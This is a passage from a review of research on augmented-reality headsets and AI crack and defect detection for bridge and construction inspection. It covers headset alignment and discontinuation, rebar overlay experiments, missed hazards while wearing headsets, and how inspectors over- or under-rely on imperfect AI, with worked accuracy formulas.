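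In earlier field demonstrations, the headset marked its results in the wrong place on the steel because its 3D model of the bridge did not line up with the real one. New code from the headset's manufacturer improved the alignment considerably in a demonstration on a steel bridge in the second quarter of 2026. Kansas DOT shows the improvement in pictures but gives no measured offset, so it is unclear whether the marks are accurate enough to show where a crack ends.

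The researchers plan to test the tools on a large girder with realistic cracks and corrosion, and on bridges in the partner states. They also plan to work closely with Kansas's inspection crew. Their quarterly reports through June 2026 described demonstrations and software tests, but no results from inspectors using the tools. The project was then 42% complete and behind schedule because of staffing delays, and the team warned that it might need another year.

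### Headsets that are no longer sold

Most of the headset studies so far used the HoloLens 2, which a transportation department can no longer buy new. Microsoft stopped making it on October 1, 2024, according to *HoloLens to Be Discontinued in 2027* (Foley, 2024). Microsoft lists it as out of stock everywhere. Existing headsets will receive security and bug fixes until December 31, 2027.

The Kansas project has moved to the Magic Leap 2, which has also been discontinued. In the forum thread *Magic Leap 2 No Longer for Sale in Japan?*, Magic Leap said that worldwide sales would end in March 2026 and that it had no further product plans to announce. The company will support existing devices until December 31, 2027. In September 2026, Magic Leap (2026) described its new business as supplying display components and helping other firms build devices.

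The four-state project is due to finish in September 2027, three months before that support ends. If it takes the extra year, the headset application will be ready nine months after support ends.

Moving the software to another headset will take work. The Kansas team's new method for projecting results onto surfaces ran on a desktop computer but failed on the Magic Leap 2. The database also needed a specially prepared file because the headset has an unusual processor. Virginia's request for a system that does not depend on one company's headset therefore looks sensible, and the tablet application may be the more useful product.

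### No test yet on cracks that inspectors have to find

The Kansas researchers have not published a comparison of inspectors with and without the tool on cracks whose location the inspectors did not know. In the 2024 demonstration, one person wore the headset and examined a girder whose crack the researchers had already mapped. The demonstration showed that the equipment worked together and that the dots stayed in place as the wearer moved, but not that the wearer would have missed the crack without the dots. The Virginia Tech trials do not provide this comparison either, because the researchers there led people to the damage.

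Purdue's test course would suit such a comparison for image-based software. One group of inspectors could search the specimens with the headset and another without it, and the researchers could record the cracks found, the false calls and the time taken. The course would not suit the motion method, because the specimens hang still and their cracks do not open. That method could also be too slow. Recording a 10-second video of each of the 147 specimens and processing it for 30 seconds would add about an hour and 40 minutes to a four-hour inspection if the inspector waited for every result.

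One cannot predict the result of such a comparison from the software's accuracy alone. Suppose inspectors find 65% of cracks and the software finds 42%. If their misses were independent and the inspectors accepted every correct alert, together they would find about 80% (1 − 0.35 × 0.58). If the software found only cracks the inspectors would have found anyway, the total would stay at 65%. Inspectors who relied too heavily on the software could find fewer than 65%.

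## Headsets on construction sites: rebar checks and missed hazards

Researchers have tested a headset that helps inspectors compare new work with the plan by showing which reinforcing bars are in the wrong place. People work faster and more comfortably with it. But in some experiments, people wearing headsets noticed hazards later or bumped into things more often, which is a concern on building sites with forklifts, low beams and holes in the floor.

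### How the rebar overlay works

Sanei and Moreu tested a HoloLens 2 application that checks the spacing between bars. It works in four steps:

1. A program on a separate computer picks out the bars in a *point cloud*, a 3D scan consisting of many measured points.
2. The program compares the bars with the digital design and works out which ones to move, and in what order.
3. The headset reads a QR code to line up a virtual copy of the bars with the real ones.
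4. The headset highlights the spacing errors in colour and shows the wearer which way to move each bar and how far.

The software takes the measurements and finds the errors, and the wearer moves the bars. Sanei and Moreu describe the analysis as geometric and mention no trained neural network, so their experiment does not test AI image recognition.

The test piece was a grid of five vertical and five horizontal bars, with a design spacing of 127 mm and a tolerance of ±12.7 mm. The researchers made some gaps 15 to 30 mm too wide or too narrow. The smallest error was 2.3 mm outside the tolerance, which is too little to judge by eye against a virtual bar that may drift.

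Thirty people checked and corrected the grid once with a tape measure and a paper drawing and once with the headset, after about 10 minutes of training. A motion-capture system recorded their movements.

| Average result | Tape and drawing | Headset | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 440 seconds | 142 seconds | −67.7% |
| Walking distance | 43.2 m | 20.7 m | −52.0% |
| Forward lean of the upper back (trunk flexion) | 53.3° | 36.9° | −30.8% |
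| Workload (NASA Task Load Index, out of 100) | 60.8 | 33.1 | −45.6% |
| Gaps within tolerance at the end | 81.7% | 86.8% | Not significant |

The gain in comfort is convincing because the recorded postures and the participants' own ratings agree. Participants spent 41% of their time leaning more than 60° with the tape, compared with 17% with the headset. The international standard for static work advises against leaning that far for any length of time. However, the average session lasted less than ten minutes, so the experiment could not show whether a headset weighing more than half a kilogram strains the neck over a whole shift.

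The time saving is large because the headset users did not have to measure anything. Sanei and Moreu do not say whether the 142 seconds include scanning the steel and processing the scan. The participants may also have been slower with a tape than inspectors would be. They were 21 students and 9 professionals with an average age of 29, and 79% had no inspection experience.

### Whether the test could have shown a loss of accuracy

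Sanei and Moreu measured accuracy as the share of the grid's 40 gaps that were within tolerance after the participant had finished moving bars. Accuracy was 5.1 percentage points higher with the headset, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.204), so they conclude that the headset maintained accuracy.

A non-significant difference does not prove that the two methods are equally accurate, especially when scores vary this much (the standard deviation was about 20 points for each method). If each participant's two scores were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6 points worse with the headset to 16 points better. A large loss of accuracy with the headset is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

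Participants also got credit for gaps that were right from the start, and the researchers do not report how many were initially wrong. If 8 of the 40 had been wrong, a participant who moved nothing would have scored 80%. As the researchers acknowledge, the score does not separate finding an error from correcting it. A participant who overlooked a bad gap would lose the same credit as one who found it but moved the bar too far.

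The paper doesn't report which method people used first, either. If most started with the tape, they had already practised the task before they used the headset.

The biggest limitation is that the researchers never gave participants a wrong overlay. They also tested only spacing, which the software checks, and planted no other faults, such as a missing tie between two bars. An inspector who goes from one coloured bar to the next might walk past a missing tie. The experiment could show whether people struggle to follow correct instructions, but not whether they miss the software's errors or faults it doesn't check for.

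### When the wearer has to spot the error

In an earlier rebar experiment, people using augmented reality found fewer errors than people using a drawing. Abbas, Seo and Kim, in *Impact of Mobile Augmented Reality System on Cognitive Behavior and Performance*, divided 45 PhD students with some construction experience into three groups, which used a drawing, a tablet or a HoloLens. Each group looked for 20 planted errors of eight kinds. The tablet and the HoloLens overlaid the designed bars on the real ones but did not mark the errors.

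| Average result | Drawing, with optional tape | Tablet | HoloLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of 20 | 13.5 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Time | 11.9 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 6.6 minutes |

With the headset, recall fell from 68% to 48%. The groups did not differ significantly on missing and extra bars, which are easy to see because a virtual bar has no matching real one, or a real bar has no matching virtual one. The students with a tablet or headset did worse on errors that take depth perception to spot, such as too little *cover* (the thickness of concrete that will protect the steel). Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging a virtual bar's distance.

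The headset users may also have found fewer errors partly because they stopped too soon. The HoloLens group found about 1.4 errors a minute and the drawing group about 1.1, so the headset users might have caught up if they had searched for as long. A manager who looked only at the time saved would not notice that the headset users had missed more than half of the errors.

Sanei and Moreu's application avoids the depth problem because the computer compares the bars with the design. This is a good reason to let software do the measuring, but the result then depends on the scan.

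A headset can also help people who have to spot errors themselves. In *The Effect of Augmented Reality on Performance, Task Loading, and Situational Awareness*, Komolafe, Brett and colleagues (2024) had 18 people inspect casts for prefabricated concrete panels. They missed fewer errors and took less time with augmented reality than with paper blueprints. A headset's effect therefore seems to depend on the type of error and the design of the display.

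### A warning light that some workers missed

Some of the best evidence on hazards comes from experienced tradespeople. In Chaudhari's doctoral thesis at Colorado State University, *Exploring the Role of Human Centered Augmented Reality in Construction* (2025), 100 craft workers and 219 students fitted missing pipes and electrical conduits into a full-scale model. The thesis reports hazard results only for the workers.

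Each worker fitted pipes on a panel using either paper drawings or one of two virtual models in a HoloLens 2, one more detailed than the other. Ninety seconds into the task, a researcher switched on a flashing red light on the panel to represent a gas leak. The researchers had told workers to turn the light off as soon as they noticed it.

| Instructions | Never noticed the light | Noticed it but did not turn it off |
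|---|---|---|
| Paper drawings | 2.7% | 10.8% |
| Headset, less detailed model | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Headset, more detailed model | 8.6% | 17.1% |

Only six workers never noticed the light, apparently one with paper drawings and five with the headset, so the first column is weak evidence by itself. The response times are more informative. Among the 73 workers who turned off the light, both headset groups took significantly longer than the paper group. This comparison probably understates the headset's effect, because it leaves out the workers who never turned off the light, who made up a larger share of the headset groups.

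Older workers generally responded more slowly, but within the separate groups, age made a significant difference only with the more detailed model. Workers' scores on spatial ability tests did not predict their response times.

None of the workers had used an augmented-reality headset before, and they received no training with it, so some of the delay might disappear with practice. But they knew that a red light might come on and what it meant, so they would probably be worse at noticing a hazard they weren't told to expect, such as a reversing forklift.

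The same headset improved the assembly work. Chaudhari found that the more detailed models helped people finish sooner and with fewer errors and less rework, and that novices gained the most. A site manager would see these benefits every day but might not learn about the slower reactions until someone got hurt.

### Simple and complex surroundings

The risk of missing hazards may depend on where people wear the headset. In *A Dualistic Perspective of Opportunity and Risk*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested how well 48 participants identified hazards. The headset had a negligible effect in simple, safe scenes, and may even have helped, but it could make people worse at identifying hazards in complex, hazardous scenes with a heavy workload.

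The researchers measured *situation awareness*, which means noticing what is going on nearby, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. They used two standard methods. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, researchers interrupt the task and ask questions about the surroundings. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, participants rate themselves afterwards, and researchers combine the ratings:

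situation awareness = *U* − (*D* − *S*)

*U* is how well people felt they understood the situation, *D* is how much attention it demanded, and *S* is how much attention they had available. The experiment also measured task accuracy and used the NASA Task Load Index.

In a second experiment with the same self-rating method, Abbas and colleagues played recorded construction noise and had someone drive a loaded forklift trolley near the students. The average score was 12.9 with paper, 11.5 with the tablet and 10.9 with the HoloLens, but the differences were not significant. Only the HoloLens group took significantly longer than in quiet conditions. Komolafe's team also added visual and auditory distractions and found no loss of situation awareness.

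Self-ratings are weak evidence on this question because people who never noticed the forklift don't know they missed it. Experiments that record what people do, such as Chaudhari's, are stronger evidence.

### Bumped heads in a mock ship's room

In *Analyzing the Impact of Augmented Reality Head-Mounted Displays on Workers' Safety* (Camacho-Fidalgo, Judkins and colleagues, 2025), sixty people checked equipment in a room that imitated part of a cargo ship and had sensors on its obstacles. An expert guided them by video call. Each person used one of three devices: a hard hat with a built-in HoloLens 2, a RealWear headset with a small screen below the right eye, or a smartphone.

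People wearing the HoloLens hit their heads an average of 1.2 times in the low doorway to a storeroom, compared with 0.25 times for the RealWear group and never for the phone group. On one side of a raised platform, the averages were 7.2 for the HoloLens group, 3.6 for the RealWear group and 3.1 for the phone group. HoloLens users also knocked their feet and knees against the storeroom doorway more often.

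Some of the extra knocks happened because HoloLens users went through the doorway more often. They sometimes forgot that they had pinned the video-call window in one place, walked off without it and had to go back. They broke the light beam in the doorway about 2.4 times as often as phone users. The extra trips can't explain the whole difference in the storeroom, because phone users never hit their heads there.

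The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they tripped over low pipes or stepped on simulated holes and spills. They also recalled similar hazards in a questionnaire afterwards, so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the blows to the head.

Only two of the 60 participants had experience surveying ships, and the headset showed a video call instead of inspection results. The experiment is therefore better evidence about wearing a headset while moving through a cramped space than about using one to check a structure.

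### Why people miss things while wearing a headset

The HoloLens 2 can draw virtual objects only within a window about 43° wide and 29° high, while a person's natural field of view is more than 180° wide. At a distance of one metre, the window covers roughly 79 by 52 cm. To see the full width of a 5-foot virtual model at once, the wearer has to stand more than 6 feet back, which is why Chaudhari's workers kept stepping backwards and forwards.

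The wearer can still see real objects outside the augmented area but has less reason to look at them. Abbas and colleagues suggest that HoloLens users tend to keep their eyes on that area, which leaves them less alert to changes around them. The headset and hard hat can also limit side vision.

Virtual objects can also hide real ones. Many workers in Chaudhari's study complained that the virtual pipes blocked their view of the panel. In the mock ship's room, one participant said the video-call window "blocked my vision when it did not track well". A wearer who sees a solid-looking virtual bar in front of a real one may not realise the real one is there.

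People can miss things in plain view when their attention is elsewhere. Chaudhari cites an experiment by Simons and Chabris in which viewers counted the passes in a video of a ball game, and 46% failed to report a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. An overlay can have a similar effect by giving the wearer something to concentrate on.

Research on pilots suggests that the position of the information matters too. A *head-up display* shows flight information in the pilot's line of sight, so the pilot doesn't have to look down at the instruments. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) describes a NASA study in which pilots using such a display took longer to respond to an aircraft moving onto the runway, and two of eight never saw it. Eight pilots are too few to prove much, but Wickens and Long later repeated the test in a flight simulator with more statistical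 power. They showed the same symbols in both positions, and pilots still responded more slowly to the unexpected aircraft when the symbols were in their line of sight.

### How marking one target can hide another

The main question for inspectors is whether marking one defect makes them miss an unmarked one. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) summarises the most direct evidence, which comes from research with soldiers. The soldiers searched for enemy targets with a cue that was right 85% of the time. When the cue was correct, an arrow in a headset helped more than a handheld display. But cueing in the headset also made soldiers less likely to detect threats that had no cue, even high-priority ones.

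A simple model of visual search helps explain why. Suppose a person checks *n* similar objects one at a time, spending a time *T* on each, and needs a further time *a* to confirm and report the target. On average, the person finds the target about halfway through:

search time without a cue = *a* + *nT*/2

With a cue that always points to the target, the person checks only one object:

search time with a cue = *a* + *T*

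In an earlier experiment by Warden and colleagues, one such cue cut the average search from 10 seconds to 5. According to the model, the entire saving comes from checking fewer objects. That does no harm if there is only one target and the cue is correct. But a cage of reinforcing steel may have several faults, and an inspector who checks fewer bars could miss a fault that the software did not mark.

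In their own experiment, Warden and colleagues had 56 people search a room for one object among 48. The most effective cue was also the one people followed most blindly when it was wrong. Following a wrong cue is a different error from missing an unmarked target, but both become more likely when people examine the scene less carefully themselves.

The soldiers' results may not fully apply to construction, because an inspector usually has more time than a soldier and can walk around the steel for a second look. To measure the effect, researchers could have working inspectors check a rebar cage in which the headset marks some faults but not others nearby. If inspectors found fewer of the unmarked faults with the headset than with a drawing, the overlay would be causing them to miss some faults while helping them find others. Neither rebar experiment included this comparison.

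### Remedies with some evidence

Liu's team recommends that developers limit how much information a headset displays. Chaudhari's experiment partly tests this idea, because workers used two virtual models with different amounts of detail. Their response times to the warning light did not differ significantly between the two. Less detail may still help older workers, but people responded more slowly even with the simpler model than with paper drawings.

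Another option is a display that people look at only when they need it. In the mock ship's room, people with the small RealWear screen hit their heads less often than those with the HoloLens, and about as often as those with a phone. The devices also differed in weight and controls, so the screen's position may not be the only reason. But a small screen below the eye can't show a result directly over the structure, which is the main reason to give an inspector a headset.

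Software can also warn people about hazards. In *AI-Driven Assistant for Worker Safety in Future Construction* (Chang, Zhou and Hasanzadeh, 2025), 105 construction students laid bricks in a mixed-reality simulation while drones approached. An assistant reported each drone's type and direction by sound and on a display. Students first looked at a drone after an average of 7.3 seconds with the assistant and 13.3 seconds without it.

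The students' bricklaying output fell by 28%, although they rated the assistant as useful and not very distracting. Chang's team thinks the drones were the main distraction, because students kept watching them after noticing them. Some students ignored warnings about an inspection drone that did not require them to do anything. A warning system for inspectors would face the same trade-off, so it should probably warn them about a forklift heading towards them but not about every vehicle on site.

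Other advice was not tested in these experiments. The Construction Industry Institute (CII) recommends a risk assessment before anyone wears a headset on site, with particular attention to the loss of side vision. Liu's team recommends extra safety training. It might also help if inspectors turned off the overlay before walking anywhere and checked the steel again without it before approving the concrete pour. The second check would use some of the time saved, but it could reveal faults that the software had not marked.

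## Over-trust and under-trust: drone inspection with an AI that is right 80% of the time

When software marks suspected cracks in a drone's pictures, the inspector still has to decide which marks to believe, and may trust the software too much or too little. Researchers have studied this on simulated bridges, but the experiments that measured over-trust and under-trust separately involved factory workers and radiologists.

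### Simulated bridges with imperfect AI

*Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection* (Dalilian and Nembhard, 2024) compares drone inspections of a simulated bridge with and without an AI that was 80% accurate. The researchers recorded biometric and behavioural data while participants looked for damage.

Performance varied with how alert participants stayed, how intensely they processed information, where they looked and how efficiently they scanned the bridge. Different mental states mattered with and without AI, so a scanning habit that works without AI may not be the best one with it. This is plausible because an inspector using AI has to divide attention between places the software has marked and places it has not. Dalilian and Nembhard recommend designing inspection procedures around the mental work that each condition requires. In their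 summary of the experiment, they do not claim that the AI improved detection overall.

*Empirical investigation of biometric and behavioral indicators of human performance* (Dalilian, 2024), a related University of Iowa thesis, proposes a system that detects when an inspector is likely to have missed a crack. The system uses neural networks to identify signs of a miss in eye movements, drone-controller inputs and electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A warning could prompt the inspector to look again, but missed cracks are so rare on a real bridge that most warnings might be false.

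An earlier experiment at Virginia Tech measured detection directly (Van Dam, Krasner and Gabbard, 2020, *Drone-based Augmented Reality Platform for Bridge Inspection*). Twenty-eight people wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the view from a drone flying a fixed route between a bridge's columns. During each two-minute flight, they pointed a hand controller at patches of discoloured dots that represented defects. The researchers adjusted the patches so that people without help would find about 80% of the easy ones, 60% of the medium ones and 30% of the hard ones. On some flights, a red box, four red corners or a red outline marked suspected defects.

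*Augmented Reality for Infrastructure Inspection with Semi-autonomous Aerial Systems* (2020), a companion paper by the same researchers, describes the mix as 60% hits, 20% false alarms and 20% misses. If these figures describe the cues, 75% of cues marked a real defect (precision) and 75% of real defects had a cue (recall).

People found significantly more defects with the box or the corners than without cues, but no type of cue significantly reduced the number they missed. Each extra defect found should mean one fewer missed, so this inconsistency makes the benefit less certain. The cues had no significant effect on false alarms.

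Trust did not match performance. The researchers report that the outline was the only cue people trusted more than having no cue, but its effect on the number of defects found was not significant (*p* = 0.074). The trust result is also doubtful, because the paper calls it significant but prints a *p*-value of 0.30, perhaps a misprint for 0.03.

### When a person and an AI do better together

Suppose the AI says whether each image shows a crack, and an inspector then accepts or reverses its answer. Three numbers determine how often the final answer is right:

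joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, *u* is under-reliance (the share of its correct answers that the inspector reverses) and *o* is over-reliance (the share of its wrong answers that the inspector accepts). The first part of the formula counts correct answers that the inspector keeps, and the second counts wrong answers that the inspector corrects.

If an AI is right on 80 out of 100 images, and an inspector reverses 10% of its correct answers and accepts 60% of its wrong ones, the inspector keeps 72 correct answers and corrects 8 wrong ones. Together they get 80 right, the same number as the AI alone.

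| Invented case | *a* | *u* | *o* | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Inspector accepts everything | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Inspector catches more of the AI's mistakes | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Inspector stops reversing correct answers | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Better AI, same inspector | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.875 |

In the last row, the pair does better than before but worse than the new AI would do alone. Checking helps only if the inspector corrects more answers than he or she spoils:

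(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) > *a* × *u*

As the AI becomes more accurate, inspectors have fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers they could wrongly reverse. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, an inspector who reverses more than about 5% of its correct answers will be less accurate than the AI alone, even if they catch every mistake.

Over-reliance may also be hard to reduce, because images that are hard for the software, such as a faint crack in shadow, are often hard for people too.

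The formula gives a missed crack and a false alarm equal weight, so "80% accurate" can describe very different tools. Suppose 10 of 100 images show a crack. One AI finds 8 and raises 18 false alarms, while another finds 2 and raises 12 false alarms. Both are right on 80 images. An inspector should be sceptical of the first AI's alerts but should worry much more about the images the second marks as crack-free.

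To assess safety, it is therefore better to apply the formula to the cracked images alone. Then *a* is the AI's recall, and *o* is the share of the cracks missed by the AI that the inspector also misses. If the inspector opens only the flagged images, *o* is 1, as in the earlier example of 10,000 image tiles.

### Less reliable drones and tired operators

Snowil Lopes ran four studies for a 2025 dissertation at Clemson University on people who supervised two inspection drones at once, each with its own AI. Ley and Carnaroli cite this work in *Fleet Scale, Human Cost* when they discuss the strain on companies' drone operators.

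As the drones became less reliable, the operators trusted them less and reported a heavier workload. They also made more errors in two of the studies, but reliability had no significant effect on errors in the study of fatigue.

The fall in trust is encouraging because it means people noticed the problem. But the extra errors don't show whether they relied on the drones too much or too little. If *u* stayed at 0.1 and *o* at 0.6, a fall in the AI's accuracy from 90% to 70% would by itself lower joint accuracy from 85% to 75%. To learn whether operators had adjusted well, a researcher would need to count the correct alerts they rejected and the wrong ones they accepted.

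Tired operators trusted the drones less and found the work harder, but they did not make significantly more errors. Lopes also trained software to recognise fatigue from skin temperature, pupil size and the skin's electrical activity, measured with a smartwatch and an eye-tracker. An employer could use it to schedule breaks, but these results give little reason to expect it to detect when inspectors miss defects.

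### Explanations can raise trust without improving decisions

Developers often try to correct misplaced trust by explaining how the software reached its answer. *Effects of Automation and Transparency on Human Psychophysiological States* describes an experiment with a tool that assesses the safety of scaffolding designs. Four groups of participants each used a version with more or less automation and more or less *transparency*, meaning explanation of the system's logic. The researchers measured trust, workload and situational awareness with questionnaires and EEG.

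The amount of automation made no significant difference. Participants trusted the more transparent versions more and thought those versions performed better, especially when the tool was less automated. The performance ratings came from a questionnaire and don't measure how many unsafe scaffolds participants caught.

More trust can improve or reduce accuracy. In the earlier example of an inspector working with an 80% accurate AI, an explanation might halve under-reliance, from 10% to 5%, but also increase over-reliance. Joint accuracy would improve from 80% to 82% if over-reliance rose from 60% to 70%, but fall to 78% if over-reliance rose to 90%. A trust questionnaire could give the same score in both cases.

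Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical, or even too simple, can strengthen misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Getting people to check the output themselves was a more promising remedy.

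### Heat maps for factory workers and radiologists

An explanation is more likely to help if it makes the software's answer easier to check. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested this at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The analysis covered 48 employees, averaging almost 14 years' experience, who each examined the same 200 pictures of circuit boards. Twenty-eight of the boards had missing, wrong or faulty components.

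All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from the AI. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes. In half of the experiment, workers also saw a *heat map*, a coloured overlay that showed where the AI suspected a defect.

The researchers then ran a similar experiment online with 113 American radiologists. Each examined 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a *lung lesion* (an area of abnormal tissue). The table combines the published results with the formula for joint accuracy.

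| Group | AI alone | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Joint accuracy | Defects or lesions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, score only | 97.5% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 93.3% | 82.0% |
| Factory, heat map | 97.5% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 98.6% | 93.0% |
| Radiologists, score only | 90% | 27.6% | 42.3% | 70.9% | 90.4% |
| Radiologists, heat map | 90% | 17.9% | 49.2% | 79.0% | 90.4% |

Factory workers with only a score did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they reversed too many of its correct answers. With a heat map, they reversed fewer correct answers and caught more of its mistakes, and 73% of them did better than the AI. They took about five seconds per picture with or without the heat map.

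A heat map can work well on a circuit board because the worker can compare the coloured area with the faultless board and see whether a component is missing. Chest X-rays are harder to check. Radiologists with heat maps accepted more of the AI's correct answers, but also slightly more of its wrong ones. The heat maps reduced their false alarms but didn't help them find more lesions.

The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions and the AI found 71.4%, although the radiologists seem to have done much worse on joint accuracy. They raised many more false alarms, probably because missing a lesion is more dangerous than ordering an unnecessary scan. Bridge inspectors face a similar trade-off between missing a crack and ordering an unnecessary follow-up test.

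The factory result is impressive, but it has two weaknesses as evidence on over-reliance. The AI's scores imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 pictures, so each worker had few chances to catch a mistake. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment shows that a heat map is better than a bare score but doesn't show whether either is better than ordinary inspection.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

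A larger experiment, reported in the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025), did include work without AI. In it, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays under four conditions: with or without the AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest specialists provided the reference diagnoses.

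The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' assessments on average, and it made them about 4% slower. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to them. The average effect combined gains on some X-rays with losses on others. Radiologists did better when the AI's prediction strongly indicated that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong, most of whom had been right.

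To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with a rule for combining evidence:

final log-odds = *b* × AI evidence + *d* × radiologist's own log-odds

*Log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes log 4. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1 and count only what the AI added to their own knowledge. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.87, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight.

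An inspector who thinks there is a 50% chance that a line is a crack should raise that estimate to 80% after seeing AI evidence that multiplies the odds of a crack by four. With *b* = 0.26, the estimate rises only to 59%.

Giving the AI too little weight would waste useful information, but it could not explain why some assessments got worse. To explain those, Agarwal and colleagues point to the radiologists' other mistake of treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

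Something similar could happen on a bridge. Suppose that 10% of dark lines are cracks, and that an inspector recognises one line as a water stain while the software gives it a 30% chance of being a crack. The inspector may learn nothing from the higher figure, because they already know why the line looks suspicious. An inspector who treats it as independent evidence will move away from the right answer.

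The radiologists made these mistakes even though, before they started, they had read about the AI's accuracy and seen its output for 50 example patients. Only 16% of those who answered a later survey thought the AI was inaccurate. Paying some radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

The researchers concluded that, unless people learn to combine the evidence better, it is usually best to give each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it. If radiologists used the AI's predictions correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI. The algorithm dates from 2019, and giving too little weight to the output of a more accurate one would do even more harm.

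The results from the two sets of radiologists are compatible. Senoner's team compared two forms of AI assistance, while Agarwal's compared assistance with no assistance. Radiologists could do better with a heat map than with a score alone, yet no better than they would without AI.

### Heat maps in a headset

*Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the Meta Quest 3 headset that overlays a heat map on real objects. As the wearer looks around, a computer runs an object detector on the headset's video and calculates which parts of each image influenced the result. The headset displays those parts as red points on the objects and updates them about four times a second.

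Sixteen people with AI experience used the system to find out why a detector confused groceries in a pantry. They also examined heat maps on flat, previously recorded images. They could walk around the real objects and see what misled the software. One participant noticed that points gathered on the label of a can of dog food, which resembled the label on a can of beans.

Thirteen of the 16 participants preferred the heat maps on real objects, even though these required significantly more effort. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two displays. Some participants trusted the detector more once they understood how it worked, while others trusted it less because they had found more problems. Both changes may be appropriate, so the lack of a difference in average trust is not necessarily a bad result.

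For infrastructure, the system looks most useful to engineers testing a detector before inspectors use it. They could walk around a girder and see whether the software responds to a crack or to the edge of a weld. One participant suggested using it for cracks in rails. The experiment measured workload, trust and preferences, so it doesn't show whether inspectors would catch more of the software's mistakes.

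### Which mistakes people notice

People judge an AI by the kind of mistake it makes as well as by how often it makes one. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked people to rate simulated software that highlighted pedestrians near railway tracks. Participants learned from an instruction video that the software only detected people and could not judge danger, but their ratings still depended most on how close a person was to the tracks.

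This is understandable, since failing to see someone on the track could be fatal. But it means that people evaluating an AI may blame it for failing at a task it was not designed to do. The New Mexico inspectors who expected InspectAR to scan the whole bridge had a similar misunderstanding.

In earlier research reviewed by Müller, people distrusted a detector when it failed on images that looked easy to them. An inspector who sees the software miss an obvious crack may therefore start to ignore the software, even if it is good at finding faint cracks. In one experiment, however, a detector's mistakes made people perform worse without reducing their trust in it.

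In a fault-detection task that Müller and colleagues studied in 2024, the software sometimes missed a fault and highlighted a sound area in the same image. This combination harmed people's performance more than the two errors did separately. On a bridge, the equivalent would be a box around a stain just beside an unmarked crack. The previous experiments on overlays suggest that this is dangerous because a mark can draw attention away from everything around it.

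### Applying the results to bridges and track

The factory experiment supports showing inspectors where the software suspects a defect, as most crack-detection tools already do with a box or an outline. Inspectors also need to be able to check the mark, which is easier within reach of the girder than in a blurred drone photograph. An earlier review cited by Romeo and Conti found that people are more likely to over-trust automation when its output is hard to verify. Sharp close-up images and a button that hides the overlay may therefore help more than a longer explanation.

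The Siemens workers could compare each circuit board with a reference picture of a faultless one. Bridge inspectors have no equivalent picture, because no two patches of old concrete look the same. A photograph from the last inspection could partly replace it, provided that the same crack was not already there.

The Siemens workers also looked at every picture, including those the AI had passed. At their speed of about five seconds per picture, checking the 10,000 tiles in the earlier drone example would take almost 14 hours. A bridge owner who saves that time by showing inspectors only the flagged tiles cannot expect the same results. Defects were also unusually common in the experiment, appearing in 14% of the pictures.

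*Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* proposes a stricter division of work for concrete bridge decks. The AI only displays possible cracks, and inspectors are still responsible for examining the deck up close, assessing its condition and measuring the cracks. This protects against cracks that the AI misses if inspectors actually examine the unmarked concrete.

Handing some images entirely to the AI, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest for X-rays, would be riskier for bridge inspections. It would require evidence that the software's confident answers are correct for that kind of structure and that camera, not just on the developer's test images.

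Radiologists did better when they had clinical histories. Inspectors also know things that a photograph does not show, such as where traffic bends the steel, which welds a workshop repaired and whether a stain was there two years ago. Giving a drone reviewer the drawings and maintenance records might therefore help as much as a better detector, although none of these experiments tested that on a bridge.

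An owner can measure over-reliance and under-reliance by mixing images with known defects into the normal work and recording when inspectors accept or reverse the AI's answer. The set has to include enough of the AI's mistakes. At 80% accuracy, 150 images would contain about 30 wrong answers, but at the Siemens system's 97.5% accuracy, the owner would need 1,200 images to get the same number. The owner could use fewer images by choosing ones the AI gets wrong, but inspectors might then learn to distrust it more than they should on real bridges.

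## AI models that look for safety hazards in construction photographs

Safety inspectors on building sites look for hazards, such as an unguarded edge or a worker standing under a suspended load. Two kinds of software can search site photographs for these hazards.

### Object detectors and vision-language models

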